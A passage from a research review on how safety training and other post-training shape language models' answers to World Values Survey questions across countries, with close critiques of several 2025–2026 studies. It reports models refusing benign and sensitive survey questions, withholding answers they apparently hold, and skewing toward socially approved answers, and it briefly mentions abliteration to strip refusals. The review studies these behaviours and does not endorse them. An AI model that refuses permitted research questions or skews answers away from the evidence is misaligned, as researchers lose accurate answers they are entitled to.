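The 12% also leaves out the indirect effect of safety training when a model learns from the replies of another model that has already had it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama and Qwen base models on WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and tracked the positions the models took on topics such as immigration. A small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral reply about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When they instead used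 Alpaca, a dataset of everyday tasks, the same model became more supportive of immigration but hardly more neutral.

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat has this effect because the chatbot in those conversations, GPT-3.5, tends to give neutral replies that resemble refusals. The Tulu 3 mix contains about 100,000 WildChat conversations, but the chatbot in them is GPT-4. A model can therefore learn to give cautious replies from another model's examples, even if nobody labelled them as safety data.

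Their results also help explain why DPO changed Tulu 3's spread so little. In the standard preference data they examined, the chosen and rejected replies usually took nearly the same position, so training on them barely changed a model's values. Preference optimisation changed the model's values when they built pairs whose replies took clearly different positions. A rater could therefore flatten a model's answers by repeatedly choosing "never" over a 4 when the model answers as a Kenyan man, but ordinary preference data may contain few such choices.

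Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety in another open family of models, Olmo 3. They generated 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning, across 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics to contested questions about values. The "Think" models, which learn to reason before answering, lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and another 4% at DPO. The "Instruct" models, which answer directly, lost 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO. Both lines lost more at SFT than at DPO. They used the same sequence of methods on different data, so the training data probably influence how much variety each stage removes.

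This comparison is imperfect because the Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and recovered some of the lost variety. But both lines ended with just over a third of their original variety. Models that skipped SFT and DPO and were trained only with reinforcement learning on specific kinds of task kept 93% of theirs, so post-training doesn't have to narrow a model's replies this much.

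Safety training looks like an incomplete explanation at best, because variety also fell on grade-school mathematics, where 16 replies from the final models contained hardly more variety than one. In the Think line, answers to questions about values did lose more variety than average (78%), but Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to SFT examples that came from only two other models and could not represent the range of views such questions need.

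A more direct approach is to remove some of a finished model's safety training. *Abliteration* does this by editing the model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compares two models with their abliterated versions on simulated survey answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, the ratio of simulated to human variation rose from 0.85 to 0.90. For Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 0.67 to 0.45. If safety training were the main cause of the reduced variation, both ratios should have risen. A predictor that used no language model also produced less variation than humans, with a ratio of 0.72, which suggests that predicting individuals from limited information narrows the answers regardless of safety training.

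But abliteration targets refusals, and a model could stop refusing and still prefer the approved answer. The changes seen in Gemma 3 after abliteration could also come from damage to the model. Training a model without safety examples avoids this problem. The Tulu 3 developers trained an 8-billion-parameter version this way to see how removing those examples affected its other skills. Asking that version and the standard one the WVS questions would isolate the effect of the labelled safety data, although both would still have learned from replies written by safety-trained models.

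## Refusals on sensitive questions about the Middle East and North Africa

Refusals are easier to trace to safety training than a loss of spread is, because developers use that training to teach models to refuse. On the WVS, refusals cluster on a few topics. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) reports that the questions that tuned models failed to answer were mostly about whether homosexuality, domestic violence, prostitution and abortion are justifiable. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a small Llama 3.1 model refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompt wordings.

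People skip some of the same questions that models refuse. In the European data behind *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), 13.2% of respondents did not answer a question about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, one of the two highest nonresponse rates in the survey. At least one model refused that question completely, so the main analysis left it out.

Countries differ widely on homosexuality and abortion, but researchers who want complete data may avoid asking models about either. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) considered questions on both but, because of concerns about refusals, used a different question, which three models answered in all 31,500 attempts. Comparisons that avoid refusals this way leave out the questions where safety training is most likely to matter.

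When a model refuses to answer as a Libyan man, it may have accurate information about Libyan opinion but not state it, or it may lack that information. The largest attempt to distinguish these two possibilities covers the Middle East and North Africa.

### How often models refuse

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, put 864 questions to 26 models. The questions came from the WVS and the Arab Opinion Index, a face-to-face survey whose 2022 wave reached 33,300 people in 14 Arab countries. The models answered for 14 Arabic-speaking countries, Iran and Turkey. One prompt named no country. The others were persona prompts and third-person questions, each in English and in the country's own language.

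The researchers classified 29 of the questions as highly sensitive, on topics such as homosexuality, gender roles and religious tolerance. Models refused these 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.4% for benign questions such as how important family is.

Some of this excess follows from how the researchers chose the 29 questions, since they defined a highly sensitive topic as one on which safety-trained models frequently refuse or deflect. The 12.4% also shows that many non-answers have nothing to do with sensitivity. The count of refusals is too high as well, because 27% of a sample of replies classed as refusals contained an answer.

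Changes during training are better evidence. Zahraei and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the national average in the survey:

score = 1 − |model's answer − national average| / (highest option − lowest option)

A score of 1 means a perfect match. On a ten-point scale, an answer three points from the average scores 0.67. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's results on the 29 sensitive questions over the course of its training.

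| Stage | Refusals, all five prompts | Refusals, English persona prompt | Score of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 3.4% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 12.7% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 42.9% | 0.670 |
| Finished model | 35.7% | 78.7% | 0.667 |

The base model's 20.5% is probably mostly unusable text. Most finished models' non-answers were concentrated on sensitive questions, but base models' were not. Refusals doubled from SFT to DPO and nearly doubled again by the end of training. About two-thirds of the rise since SFT came after DPO, although Zahraei and colleagues emphasise DPO as the stage that introduces the refusals.

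The prompt affected the refusal rate as much as the training did. The finished model refused 79% of the time when told in English to answer as a citizen of the country, but an average of about 25% of the time with the other four prompts.

Post-training made Olmo 3 more likely to refuse, but it also moved the answers the model did give closer to the national averages. Refusing the hardest questions may explain some of this improvement, but not all of it. On questions the smaller Olmo 3 model answered at every training stage, its score rose from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after DPO.

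### Reading an answer from a refusal

Zahraei and colleagues estimated what a model would have answered from the probabilities it gave to each possible first token of its reply. A refusal usually begins with a word such as "I", but the model also gives some probability to the numbers on the answer scale. Suppose that on a four-point question it gives "I" a probability of 90%, "1" a probability of 6%, "2" a probability of 3% and "3" a probability of 1%. If we keep only the numbers and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%, they become 60%, 30% and 10%, giving an average answer of 1.5. If the national average is 2.0, this withheld answer scores 0.83.

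Earlier work gives reasons to be careful with this method. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities do not match the written answers of tuned models on American opinion questions. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a model refused all 895 questions in one category for safety reasons, so its first-token probabilities were a misleading guide to what it would write.

Zahraei and colleagues checked the method on questions that the models did answer. The most probable number matched the written answer 92.5% of the time, which addresses much of the earlier criticism for those questions. Refusals can't be checked this way because there is no written answer to compare. When a model refuses, the numbers together have only a small share of the probability, and their relative probabilities may not reflect the answer the model would give if it had to choose.

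### Whether withheld answers are more accurate

On the 29 sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave. Zahraei and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training suppresses accurate cultural knowledge without erasing it.

The gap is small. On a ten-point scale, withheld answers would miss the national average by about 2.5 points and given answers by about 2.8, so neither matches it closely.

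The paper also gives two very different p-values for the advantage of withheld answers. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. The p-value for the comparison of 0.718 with 0.690 is below 10⁻¹³. That comparison apparently counts each of a very large number of replies as separate evidence. It also mixes questions that models often refuse with questions they usually answer, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

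The second comparison avoids both problems by calculating the gap within each question and then averaging over the 29 questions. This gives a gap of 0.025 with a p-value of 0.025 (the two numbers are the same by coincidence). This is the p-value to use for a claim about sensitive questions in general, because the sample size for such a claim is the number of questions. The implied 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.047, so the true advantage could be close to zero.

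A gap this small could also depend on details of the prompt. When the researchers reversed the labels on the answer scale for one Tulu 3 model, its scores on individual questions changed by an average of 0.147. Some scores rose and others fell, but the overall average rose by 0.070, nearly three times the gap. The gap would stay the same if the reversal shifted withheld and given answers by the same amount, but the researchers don't report whether it did.

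#### A wider set of questions

Zahraei and colleagues then had three models rate all 864 questions for sensitivity without seeing how often other models refused them. This produced 222 sensitive questions, including the original 29. Across this wider set, the average gap between withheld and given answers was 0.000 (p = 0.994). They conclude that the effect is specific to the topics that safety training targets most directly. That may be right, but a chance result on 29 questions would also disappear in a larger set.

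Comparing whole distributions of answers, not just averages, gave a more favourable result. On both sets of questions, the probabilities behind refusals were closer to the survey's distribution of answers than those behind given answers. The Wasserstein distance from the survey was 0.97 scale points for refusals and 1.05 for given answers on the original 29 questions, and 1.22 and 1.26 on the wider set.

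These figures pool all 26 models, which can make withheld answers look better even if no model is more accurate when it refuses. For example, with the English persona prompt, the Olmo 3 base model nearly always answered and was inaccurate, whereas the finished model usually refused and was more accurate when it did answer. Comparing each model only with itself removes this problem. On the original 29 questions, withheld answers were then closer to the survey in 10 or 11 of 17 models, depending on the measure, but 17 coin tosses would give 11 or more heads about one time in six. The evidence is stronger in the wider set, where withheld answers were closer in 15 of 19 models on two measures and 12 of 19 on the third.

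Even these results may not reflect knowledge about a country. If people there split evenly between four options, a model with no information that gives each option 25% will match them perfectly, while one that is certain of option 2 will match them badly. Tuned models usually put nearly all their probability on one answer. If their probabilities are flatter when they refuse, the withheld answers will often look closer to a divided population for this reason alone.

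#### Differences between countries

The score also can't show whether refusals hide differences between countries. If national averages on a ten-point question run from 1.1 to 2.5, a model leaning toward 1.5 for every country is off by at most a point and scores at least 0.89. Zahraei and colleagues found only a weak signal of country-specific information in the withheld answers. Some models probably do withhold a roughly accurate picture of opinion in the region, but there is little evidence that it accurately reflects how Tunisia differs from Qatar.

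### Suppressed answers and wrong ones

Zahraei and colleagues sorted the 29 questions by how often models refused to answer and how accurate their answers were when they did. They classed 11 questions as suppressed because models often refused them but were otherwise fairly accurate. They classed 9 as wrongly represented because models answered them readily but inaccurately, and the other 9 as well matched. A statistical grouping with no preset cutoff also separated the 11 suppressed questions from the wrongly represented ones. The researchers themselves chose where to divide the wrongly represented questions from the well matched ones.

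They illustrate the distinction with two topics. They say models often refuse questions about sexual minorities but are reasonably accurate when they answer, whereas they rarely refuse questions about gender equality but answer them poorly. Their results by topic for tuned models with the English persona prompt support only part of this claim.

| Topic | Questions | Refusal rate | Score when answered |
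|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual minorities | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |

Models refused questions about sexual minorities almost twice as often as those about gender equality, but their answers on the two topics were equally inaccurate. The results on domestic violence fit the description of suppression better, because models refused those questions fairly often but scored highest on them. That may not require much knowledge of the region, though, since a model that gives the socially approved answer for every country will score well wherever most people tell interviewers that violence is never justified.

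Some answers labeled "wrongly represented" could also be effects of safety training. A model might have accurate information about opinion in Egypt but always give the egalitarian answer to questions about women. Because it would refuse nothing and score badly, Zahraei and colleagues' method would label its answers wrongly represented. The score can't identify such cases because it ignores whether an answer is too egalitarian or not egalitarian enough. The 11 suppressed questions cover only refusals, so safety training may have changed answers to other questions too.

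### Third-person questions

If models withhold accurate answers, they might give them when the question is less personal. When told in English to answer as a citizen of one of the countries, models refused 24.1% of the sensitive questions, slightly more than the 21.8% they refused when the prompt named no country. With a third-person question instead, refusals fell to 17.6% and the average score on sensitive questions rose by 0.030.

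Some individual cases look like suppression. An Olmo 3 model refused to say, as a Libyan, how justifiable homosexuality is, but answered 1 ("never") when asked in the third person. That answer is close to the Libyan average of 1.1 and goes against the tolerant answer that safety training would favour. Other examples are weaker evidence. Two models refused to say, as an Egyptian, whether terrorism is justifiable, and then answered 1 in the third person. The Egyptian average is also 1.1, but a model could get this right without knowing anything about Egypt.

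Zahraei and colleagues also predicted that third-person questions would draw out the accurate withheld answers first, so the answers still withheld would be less accurate. The results fit this prediction. On sensitive questions, withheld answers were closer to the survey than given ones with persona prompts, but further from it with third-person questions. Less sensitive questions did not show this reversal. However, changing the prompt also changes which models refuse and for which countries, and that could produce part of the reversal.

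Third-person answers had better averages than persona answers, but they clustered around the national average, so their overall distribution was slightly further from the survey. This is unsurprising, because a question about what people in a country think calls for a typical answer. A researcher who used third-person questions to simulate individual Moroccans would lose even more of the variation within the country.

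Changing the internal workings of Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 also made them answer questions they had refused. This suggests that refusing is partly separate from choosing an answer, but it does not show that the new answers are accurate.

### Arabic prompts

Switching from English to Arabic prompts produced the study's clearest loss of differences between countries. Models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic. The standard deviation across the countries' answers fell by 33.5% for third-person questions and 15.7% for persona prompts.

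Real opinion in these countries is more varied. In the survey data, the Maghreb countries of north-west Africa resemble one another, and the Gulf states form a separate group. Prompting in Arabic lowered average accuracy scores by 0.016 for persona prompts and 0.033 for third-person questions.

Refusals don't explain why models' answers for different countries became harder to tell apart when prompts switched from English to the local language. With persona prompts, the switch reduced refusals on sensitive questions from 24.1% to 15.8%. Zahraei and colleagues report the convergence for questions in general, not specifically for sensitive ones. The answers seem to converge because the prompt's language shapes them more than the country it names.

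The size of the effect varies between models. Differences between Arab countries shrank by 51.9% in Llama 3.1 and by 22.6% in ALLaM, a model developed for Arabic. They grew by 65.5% in the large Olmo 3 base model, probably because it handled Arabic erratically. Post-training may therefore help shrink these differences without safety training being the cause, for example by making a model respond more consistently to Arabic.

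### Models that rarely refuse

The finished 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model refused sensitive questions 25 percentage points more often than benign ones, while GPT-5 refused them about 3 points less often. GPT-5 was the only one of the 26 models to combine high accuracy on sensitive questions with few refusals, scoring 0.756 with third-person questions. The gap between the two refusal rates had no clear relationship with model size. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on how developers train a model and is not an unavoidable result of safety training.

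But a model that answers may still favour socially approved answers. In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models pairs of short stories that were identical except for the person the evidence was against. In one pair, parents looking for a babysitter distrust a candidate who has been a bad influence on their children. When the candidate was a man, GPT-5.5 agreed that the parents considered him untrustworthy with children. When the candidate was a transgender woman, with the same evidence against her, GPT-5.5 answered no and warned against generalising from gender identity.

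Across 2,032 pairs, Deng and colleagues measured how often a model that accepted the evidence against the person outside the stereotyped group rejected the same evidence against the person within it. The rates ranged from 4.7% to 18.9%, with 7.5% for GPT-5.5 and 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. The seven people who took a sample of the test never made this error. The models rarely refused, so nearly all their errors were wrong answers.

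Some of these errors are ordinary inconsistency, since models also made the opposite mistake of accepting the evidence only when it was against the stereotyped group. GPT-5.5 did this in 4.4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3.6%, which leaves net leans of about 3 and 7 points, respectively. Six of the 25 models made the opposite mistake significantly more often than the first.

The stories contain no national differences, so they can't show whether the lean toward socially desirable answers erases any. They do show that a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a model isn't pushed toward such answers. GPT-5 could skew its answers about Egypt or Iran without refusing any questions. Even its score of 0.756 corresponds to an average error of about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale.

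## Written principles and advice across countries: the case of Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, using a method known as Constitutional AI. Researchers can compare Claude's answers with the principles Anthropic has published, whereas with most models they can only guess what the raters approved of.

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 55 WVS questions on topics where national averages differ widely. In one set of prompts, Pourdavood asked Claude to choose the option that best represented its own view. In another, each question was reworded as a request for advice. Claude was not asked to portray anyone in either set, so the results show its default positions and whether they change with the user's country, not how well it can predict survey answers.

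### Claude's answers to survey questions

Claude's answers correlated most strongly with Germany's pattern (0.861), followed by those of the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States ranked 14th (0.769) and Libya last (0.284). The confidence intervals for Germany and the United States overlap widely, so the exact order is uncertain.

A correlation only shows whether Claude and a country tend to give high and low answers to the same questions. A country whose average was one point below Claude's answer on every question would still have a correlation of 1. To measure how extreme Claude's answers were, Pourdavood asked each question five times and checked whether the answers fell within the range of 90 national averages. They fell outside it on 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers. The table shows some of these questions.

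| Question | Claude's answer | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 1.12–9.02 |
| Parents beating children is justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.23–6.01 |
| Men make better political leaders (1–4, 4 = strongly disagree) | 4 | 1.73–3.69 |
| Drug addicts as neighbours (1 = objects, 2 = does not) | 2 | 1.01–1.64 |
| An army takeover is a feature of democracy (1–11) | 1 | 2.87–8.58 |
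| Incomes should be more equal (1–10, 1 = more equal) | 2 | 4.37–9.37 |

The instruction to take a survey made Claude more likely to answer but hardly changed its answers. Without it, refusals rose from 14.9% to 44.4%. On the 33 questions that Claude answered both with and without the instruction, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.98. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave much the same answers as Sonnet 4.

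### One respondent against national averages

Pourdavood concludes that Claude takes positions that no human population holds. This result is partly due to the test's arithmetic, which compares a single respondent with averages.

The question about drug addicts shows the problem best. Someone who objects to having them as neighbours scores 1, and someone who doesn't scores 2. Both scores lie outside the range of national averages, so any person's answer is "beyond all countries". Eight of the 55 questions ask about neighbours in this way.

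Longer scales leave more room, but a national average still reaches 10 only if everybody answers 10. The highest average on homosexuality, 9.02, could come from a country where 80% of people answer 10 and the rest average about 5, so Claude's answer of 10 would be the most common one there. Likewise, 87% of Americans in the WVS said that wife-beating is never justifiable. That is the lowest answer on the scale, so it falls below every national average unless some country was unanimous.

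Repeating the questions doesn't solve this. The five runs show how much Claude's answers vary, and on 40 of the 47 questions the answers didn't vary.

The answers about income and the army are harder to dismiss. Claude's 2 on income isn't at the end of the scale, yet it is 2.4 points below the lowest national average. Many individuals would also answer 2, but perhaps few hold such strong positions on dozens of questions at once. Someone could settle this by applying the same test to individual respondents in the WVS data and counting how often each fell outside the national range, which Pourdavood did not do.

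Claude looks less unusual on a combined index of self-expression values, which include tolerance and personal autonomy. Pourdavood calculated a score of 1.881 for Claude and 1.869 for Denmark, the highest-scoring country. Since Denmark's score is an average, many individual Danes probably score higher than Claude.

### Why principles might push answers to the end of a scale

Pourdavood first attributes the extreme answers to the wording of the principles. Some use superlatives, favouring the response that is "least discriminatory" or that most supports equality. A model using such a principle to compare answers about homosexuality would choose a 9 over an 8 and a 10 over a 9. The principle doesn't specify a point at which more tolerance stops being better, so repeated comparisons favour the end of the scale. Human raters may prefer more moderate answers because their own views are often more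 moderate.

In the formula for the pull toward approved answers, a principle of this kind would give every country the same norm, at the end of the scale. A strong pull would therefore shrink the differences between countries.

Some of Claude's answers fit this explanation. It chose the end of the scale on questions about gay people, women and unpopular neighbours, where discrimination is an obvious concern. Where that concern is less obvious, its answers were often more moderate, with 5 for prostitution, 3 for suicide and either 7 or 10 for divorce. But Claude also gave sex before marriage a 10, which a rule against discrimination doesn't explain. Many liberal Europeans would also be more accepting of homosexuality than of prostitution, so that difference in Claude's answers may not come from its constitution.

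The study had no control model trained without a constitution. Haiku can't serve as one because Anthropic trained it similarly. Pourdavood acknowledges that the training text and other parts of post-training may also have contributed.

A rough comparison with other developers' models gives little sign that Claude is unusual. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey and measured how far their default answers in English were from those of people in 13 countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.32 for Qwen3-235B, 0.34 for GPT-5.4 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

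If Claude's constitution made it unusually extreme, its answers should have differed from people's more than the other models' answers did. This comparison is imperfect because the models declined to answer different questions and the developers differ in much more than their written principles.

### Advice to users in twelve countries

A father whose son comes out as gay might ask Claude what to do, but most people don't ask it to rate homosexuality from 1 to 10. In Pourdavood's version of the father's problem, his parents want him to tell his son that being gay is wrong, while his wife wants to support the son fully. Pourdavood asked for advice on 55 such problems, first without naming a country and then with a sentence placing the user in one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Nigeria and Egypt.

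Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 read the 715 replies and rated each on the original WVS scale. A human coder checked 40 of them and never differed from the model by more than a point. This suggests the ratings are consistent, but Pourdavood notes that both coders may share a Western perspective. The ratings also have to be inferred from the advice. A father can love and support his gay son while believing that homosexuality is never justifiable, so advice to support the son doesn't necessarily imply a high rating.

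Naming a country hardly changed the average score. The standardised effects ranged from −0.174 for Bangladesh to +0.089 for France. None was statistically significant, and all were below 0.2 in magnitude, the usual threshold for a small effect.

Real changes could cancel out in these averages, though, because the WVS scales don't all run in the same direction and Pourdavood doesn't describe reversing any of them before averaging. If naming Egypt lowered the score for homosexuality from 9 to 7 and raised the score for the death penalty from 1 to 3, both scores could have moved toward Egyptian opinion, but the average change would be zero.

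Pourdavood also counted changes question by question, which avoids this problem. Of 545 combinations of question and country, 407 showed no change. Of the 138 that changed, 83 (60%) moved toward the named country's average and 55 moved away. If chance produced equal numbers of moves in each direction, the excess toward the average is only 28 moves, or about 5% of all combinations.

Even that excess may not reflect knowledge of the countries. When advice starts near the end of a scale, most changes bring it closer to most national averages. The coder never gave more than 9 on a ten-point question, so any change from a 9 on homosexuality would move the advice toward almost every country. Pourdavood ran each prompt only once per condition, with a setting that lets Claude's wording vary, so some changes are probably random. A more informative test would check whether naming Egypt moves the advice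 further toward Egyptian opinion than naming Sweden does.

The 407 unchanged scores are the more important result. They suggest that, on most of these problems, Claude's advice implies roughly the same position for users in different countries.

Claude also usually takes a side. In 61.4% of replies, it discussed several views but leaned toward one, and in 29.8% it gave a clear recommendation. It weighed the views equally in 5.3% and deferred to the user's culture or personal values in 3.5%. On gender and family, 80% of replies gave a clear recommendation and none deferred. On moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia, 13% gave a clear recommendation and 8.5% deferred. These proportions were similar across countries.

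### Advice from three models

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model advised users from ten countries on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, move abroad despite having ageing parents or challenge a manager.

The design separates the effect of a user's language from the effect of naming the country. For nine of the countries, the prompts were in the local language with no country named, in the local language with the country named, or in English with the country named. Nigeria's prompts were all in English. An English prompt with no country named served as the American baseline. Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, rated the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

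Jeripity Venkata then took the rating of the advice for each country and subtracted a score for that country based on WVS answers. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85 points), and for India it was 0.82. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than local values, by 0.43 points.

#### The wrong survey questions

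These gaps are not reliable, because most of the country scores come from the wrong questions. Jeripity Venkata identifies five questions by number and topic, but four of those numbers belong to questions on other topics in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Topic according to the study | Actual WVS question | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree the parents chose, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
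| Gender roles (Q75) | Confidence in universities | A woman's career after marriage |
| Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | An arranged marriage, an unhappy marriage |
| Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives | Moving abroad, reporting a relative |
| Religion (Q6) | Importance of religion | Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event |

This seems to be more than a labelling mistake. China has the lowest possible score on Q71, which fits a question about confidence in the government, since 93% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the central government in an earlier WVS wave. So the 1.85-point gap on women's careers, one of the study's largest, is apparently between advice about a marriage and confidence in universities.

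The scales for countries and advice don't match either. Several countries score exactly 1 or 5, probably because the calculation stretched the range of national averages to fill the scale, so that 5 means "highest of the countries compared". Jeripity Venkata instead explains these scores as national averages at the very end of the survey scale, which would require everyone in the country to give the same answer. A rating of 5 for a piece of advice means "strongly individualist", so subtracting one score from the other doesn't yield a meaningful gap.

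Japan's result depends heavily on this scoring. Its country score is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so any advice rated below the maximum counts as too collectivist. The advice to Japanese users averaged about 3.7, on the individualist side of the scale. Jeripity Venkata attributes the reversal to outdated stereotypes and shows that it persists without the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, but that calculation still includes two of the four dilemmas with a score of 5.00.

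#### What the ratings still show

Comparisons between pieces of advice don't depend on the country scores. With English prompts that differed only in the country named, the advice averaged 3.05 for India, 3.50 for Japan, China and Mexico, 3.78 for Nigeria and 4.40 for Germany, against an American baseline of 4.23. So the three models together adapted their advice to the country, and they gave Japanese users less individualist advice than American users. These comparisons don't show whether Japanese users would find that advice too collectivist.

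Part of the variation could come from the raters, because their instructions stated which country the user was from. This can be checked for Nigeria, because its English prompts that didn't name a country were the same as the American baseline. The replies averaged 4.17 when raters were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the user was American, so this information made little difference in this case. Naming Nigeria in the prompt lowered the average to about 3.8.

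The evidence for Claude alone is weaker. Naming a country in English reduced Claude's individualism by 0.55 standard deviations relative to the American baseline, but the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1.35 to an increase of 0.13. The baseline had only ten replies per model.

When the country was named in both the English and local-language versions, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. The effects for Claude and Gemini are small, and their statistical significance is borderline once we allow for testing three models.

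Claude and GPT-5.4 had almost identical average ratings, differing by 0.017 standard deviations, while Gemini's advice was less individualist. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's constitution contributes to its individualism, but GPT-5.4 was just as individualist without Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI has its own written principles, so GPT-5.4 is only a partial control.

### Where the advice studies disagree

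Pourdavood found that naming a country made almost no difference to Claude's advice, while Jeripity Venkata reports a sizeable effect across three models. Their results for Claude are compatible, since Jeripity Venkata's confidence interval for Claude includes zero.

The studies also measured different things. Suppose a woman's husband wants her to give up her job. Claude might advise her to keep it whether she lives in Germany or India, but in the answer for India it might also suggest involving both families in the discussion. Pourdavood's coder would probably record the same position on women's work for both answers, while Jeripity Venkata's raters could give the answer for India a lower score for individualism.

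The two studies point in opposite directions on Japan. Pourdavood found that Claude's default answers were further toward self-expression than Japan's national average, and that naming a country barely changed Claude's advice. Jeripity Venkata found advice to Japanese users too collectivist, but this result is weaker because of the problems with the country scores.

### Newer Claude models

Several studies from the second half of 2026 have tested newer versions of Claude, and their results suggest that its answers can change. When Wedgwood and colleagues added "I am from" and a country's name to questions in that country's language, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved an average of 0.150 from its default English ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, but came only 0.018 closer to the answers of people from that country. On a ten-point question, this means moving about 1.4 points but getting less than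 0.2 points closer.

Some of the movement came from language alone. When no country was named, Claude's answers moved by 0.105 and ended up slightly further from those of people interviewed in the same language. Asking Claude to answer as a person from the country moved them by 0.192 but brought them only 0.019 closer.

No single answer can match a divided population. If half a country answers 1 and half answers 10, every answer is at a distance of 0.5. But other models faced the same limit, and Gemini's answers were 0.059 closer than Claude's with the same persona prompt. Claude therefore seems to adjust its answers to the country, but not very accurately.

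The values Claude expresses in real conversations also vary with language. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 309,815 conversations with three models, including Opus 4.7, in 20 languages. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, it found that Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most concern for accuracy in English and Russian. These are largely differences in manner, so Claude could still take the same position on women's work in every language.

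Language and stated identity can affect advice differently. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about problems with family, friends, partners and colleagues. When the models answered in English as a "native speaker" of another language, they recommended confrontation more often than when they answered in that language. Won and Hu did not ask native speakers which advice was closer to their own, so the study can't show which method represents a culture better.

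The best evidence on what a recent Claude model knows about countries comes from Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and three other models how people's answers to WVS questions would be distributed in each of 40 countries. They then placed each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to self-expression.

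Naming the country reduced Claude's average error on this map from about 0.49 to 0.18 units. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. Claude's estimates were somewhat out of date, and the survey wave they matched best was on average seven years older than the country's latest one. Japan was among the five countries that the four models placed least accurately. This is better evidence that models misjudge Japan than Jeripity Venkata's reversal is.

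Claude also placed countries too close together, but the pattern doesn't fit a pull toward tolerant answers. It preserved 88% of the spread between countries on the self-expression axis, which includes tolerance and gender equality, but only 65% on the traditional–secular axis. Its estimates were slightly too high on self-expression, by 0.04 units, and too traditional by a similar amount. Claude was estimating a population's answers, so its advice might still be much more uniform across countries. But Opus 4.8 evidently has considerable information about how countries differ, including on topics where safety training would favour a single answer.

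## Other causes of flattening, and evidence against the claim

Besides safety training, other kinds of tuning can make a model's answers for different countries alike, as can gaps in what the base model expresses or a narrow choice of answers for raters. Several studies have found flattening of this kind, but a few have found that tuned models distinguish between countries better than untuned ones do.

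### Tuning on survey answers

Tuning a model on survey answers is a useful comparison because the training data contain no refusals or harm ratings. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tuned six chat models on about 24,000 WVS answers from 14 countries. The models then answered 31 questions in the role of other WVS respondents from the same countries. The questions covered topics such as trust in banks, interest in politics and attendance at religious services, but not homosexuality, abortion or domestic violence.

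Zhang and colleagues measured how much answers differed between simulated people from different countries. For two answers on an ordered scale, the difference is

difference = |answer A − answer B| / (number of options − 1)

For questions whose answers have no natural order, the difference between two answers is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are identical. The diversity score is the average difference, multiplied by 100.

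| Model | Before survey tuning | After | After, without American and Australian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The score for real people was 37.9. Every model lost more than half of its diversity, although its answers came closer to people's on average. Leaving out the American and Australian respondents made no consistent difference, so a surplus of Western answers in the tuning data probably did not cause the loss.

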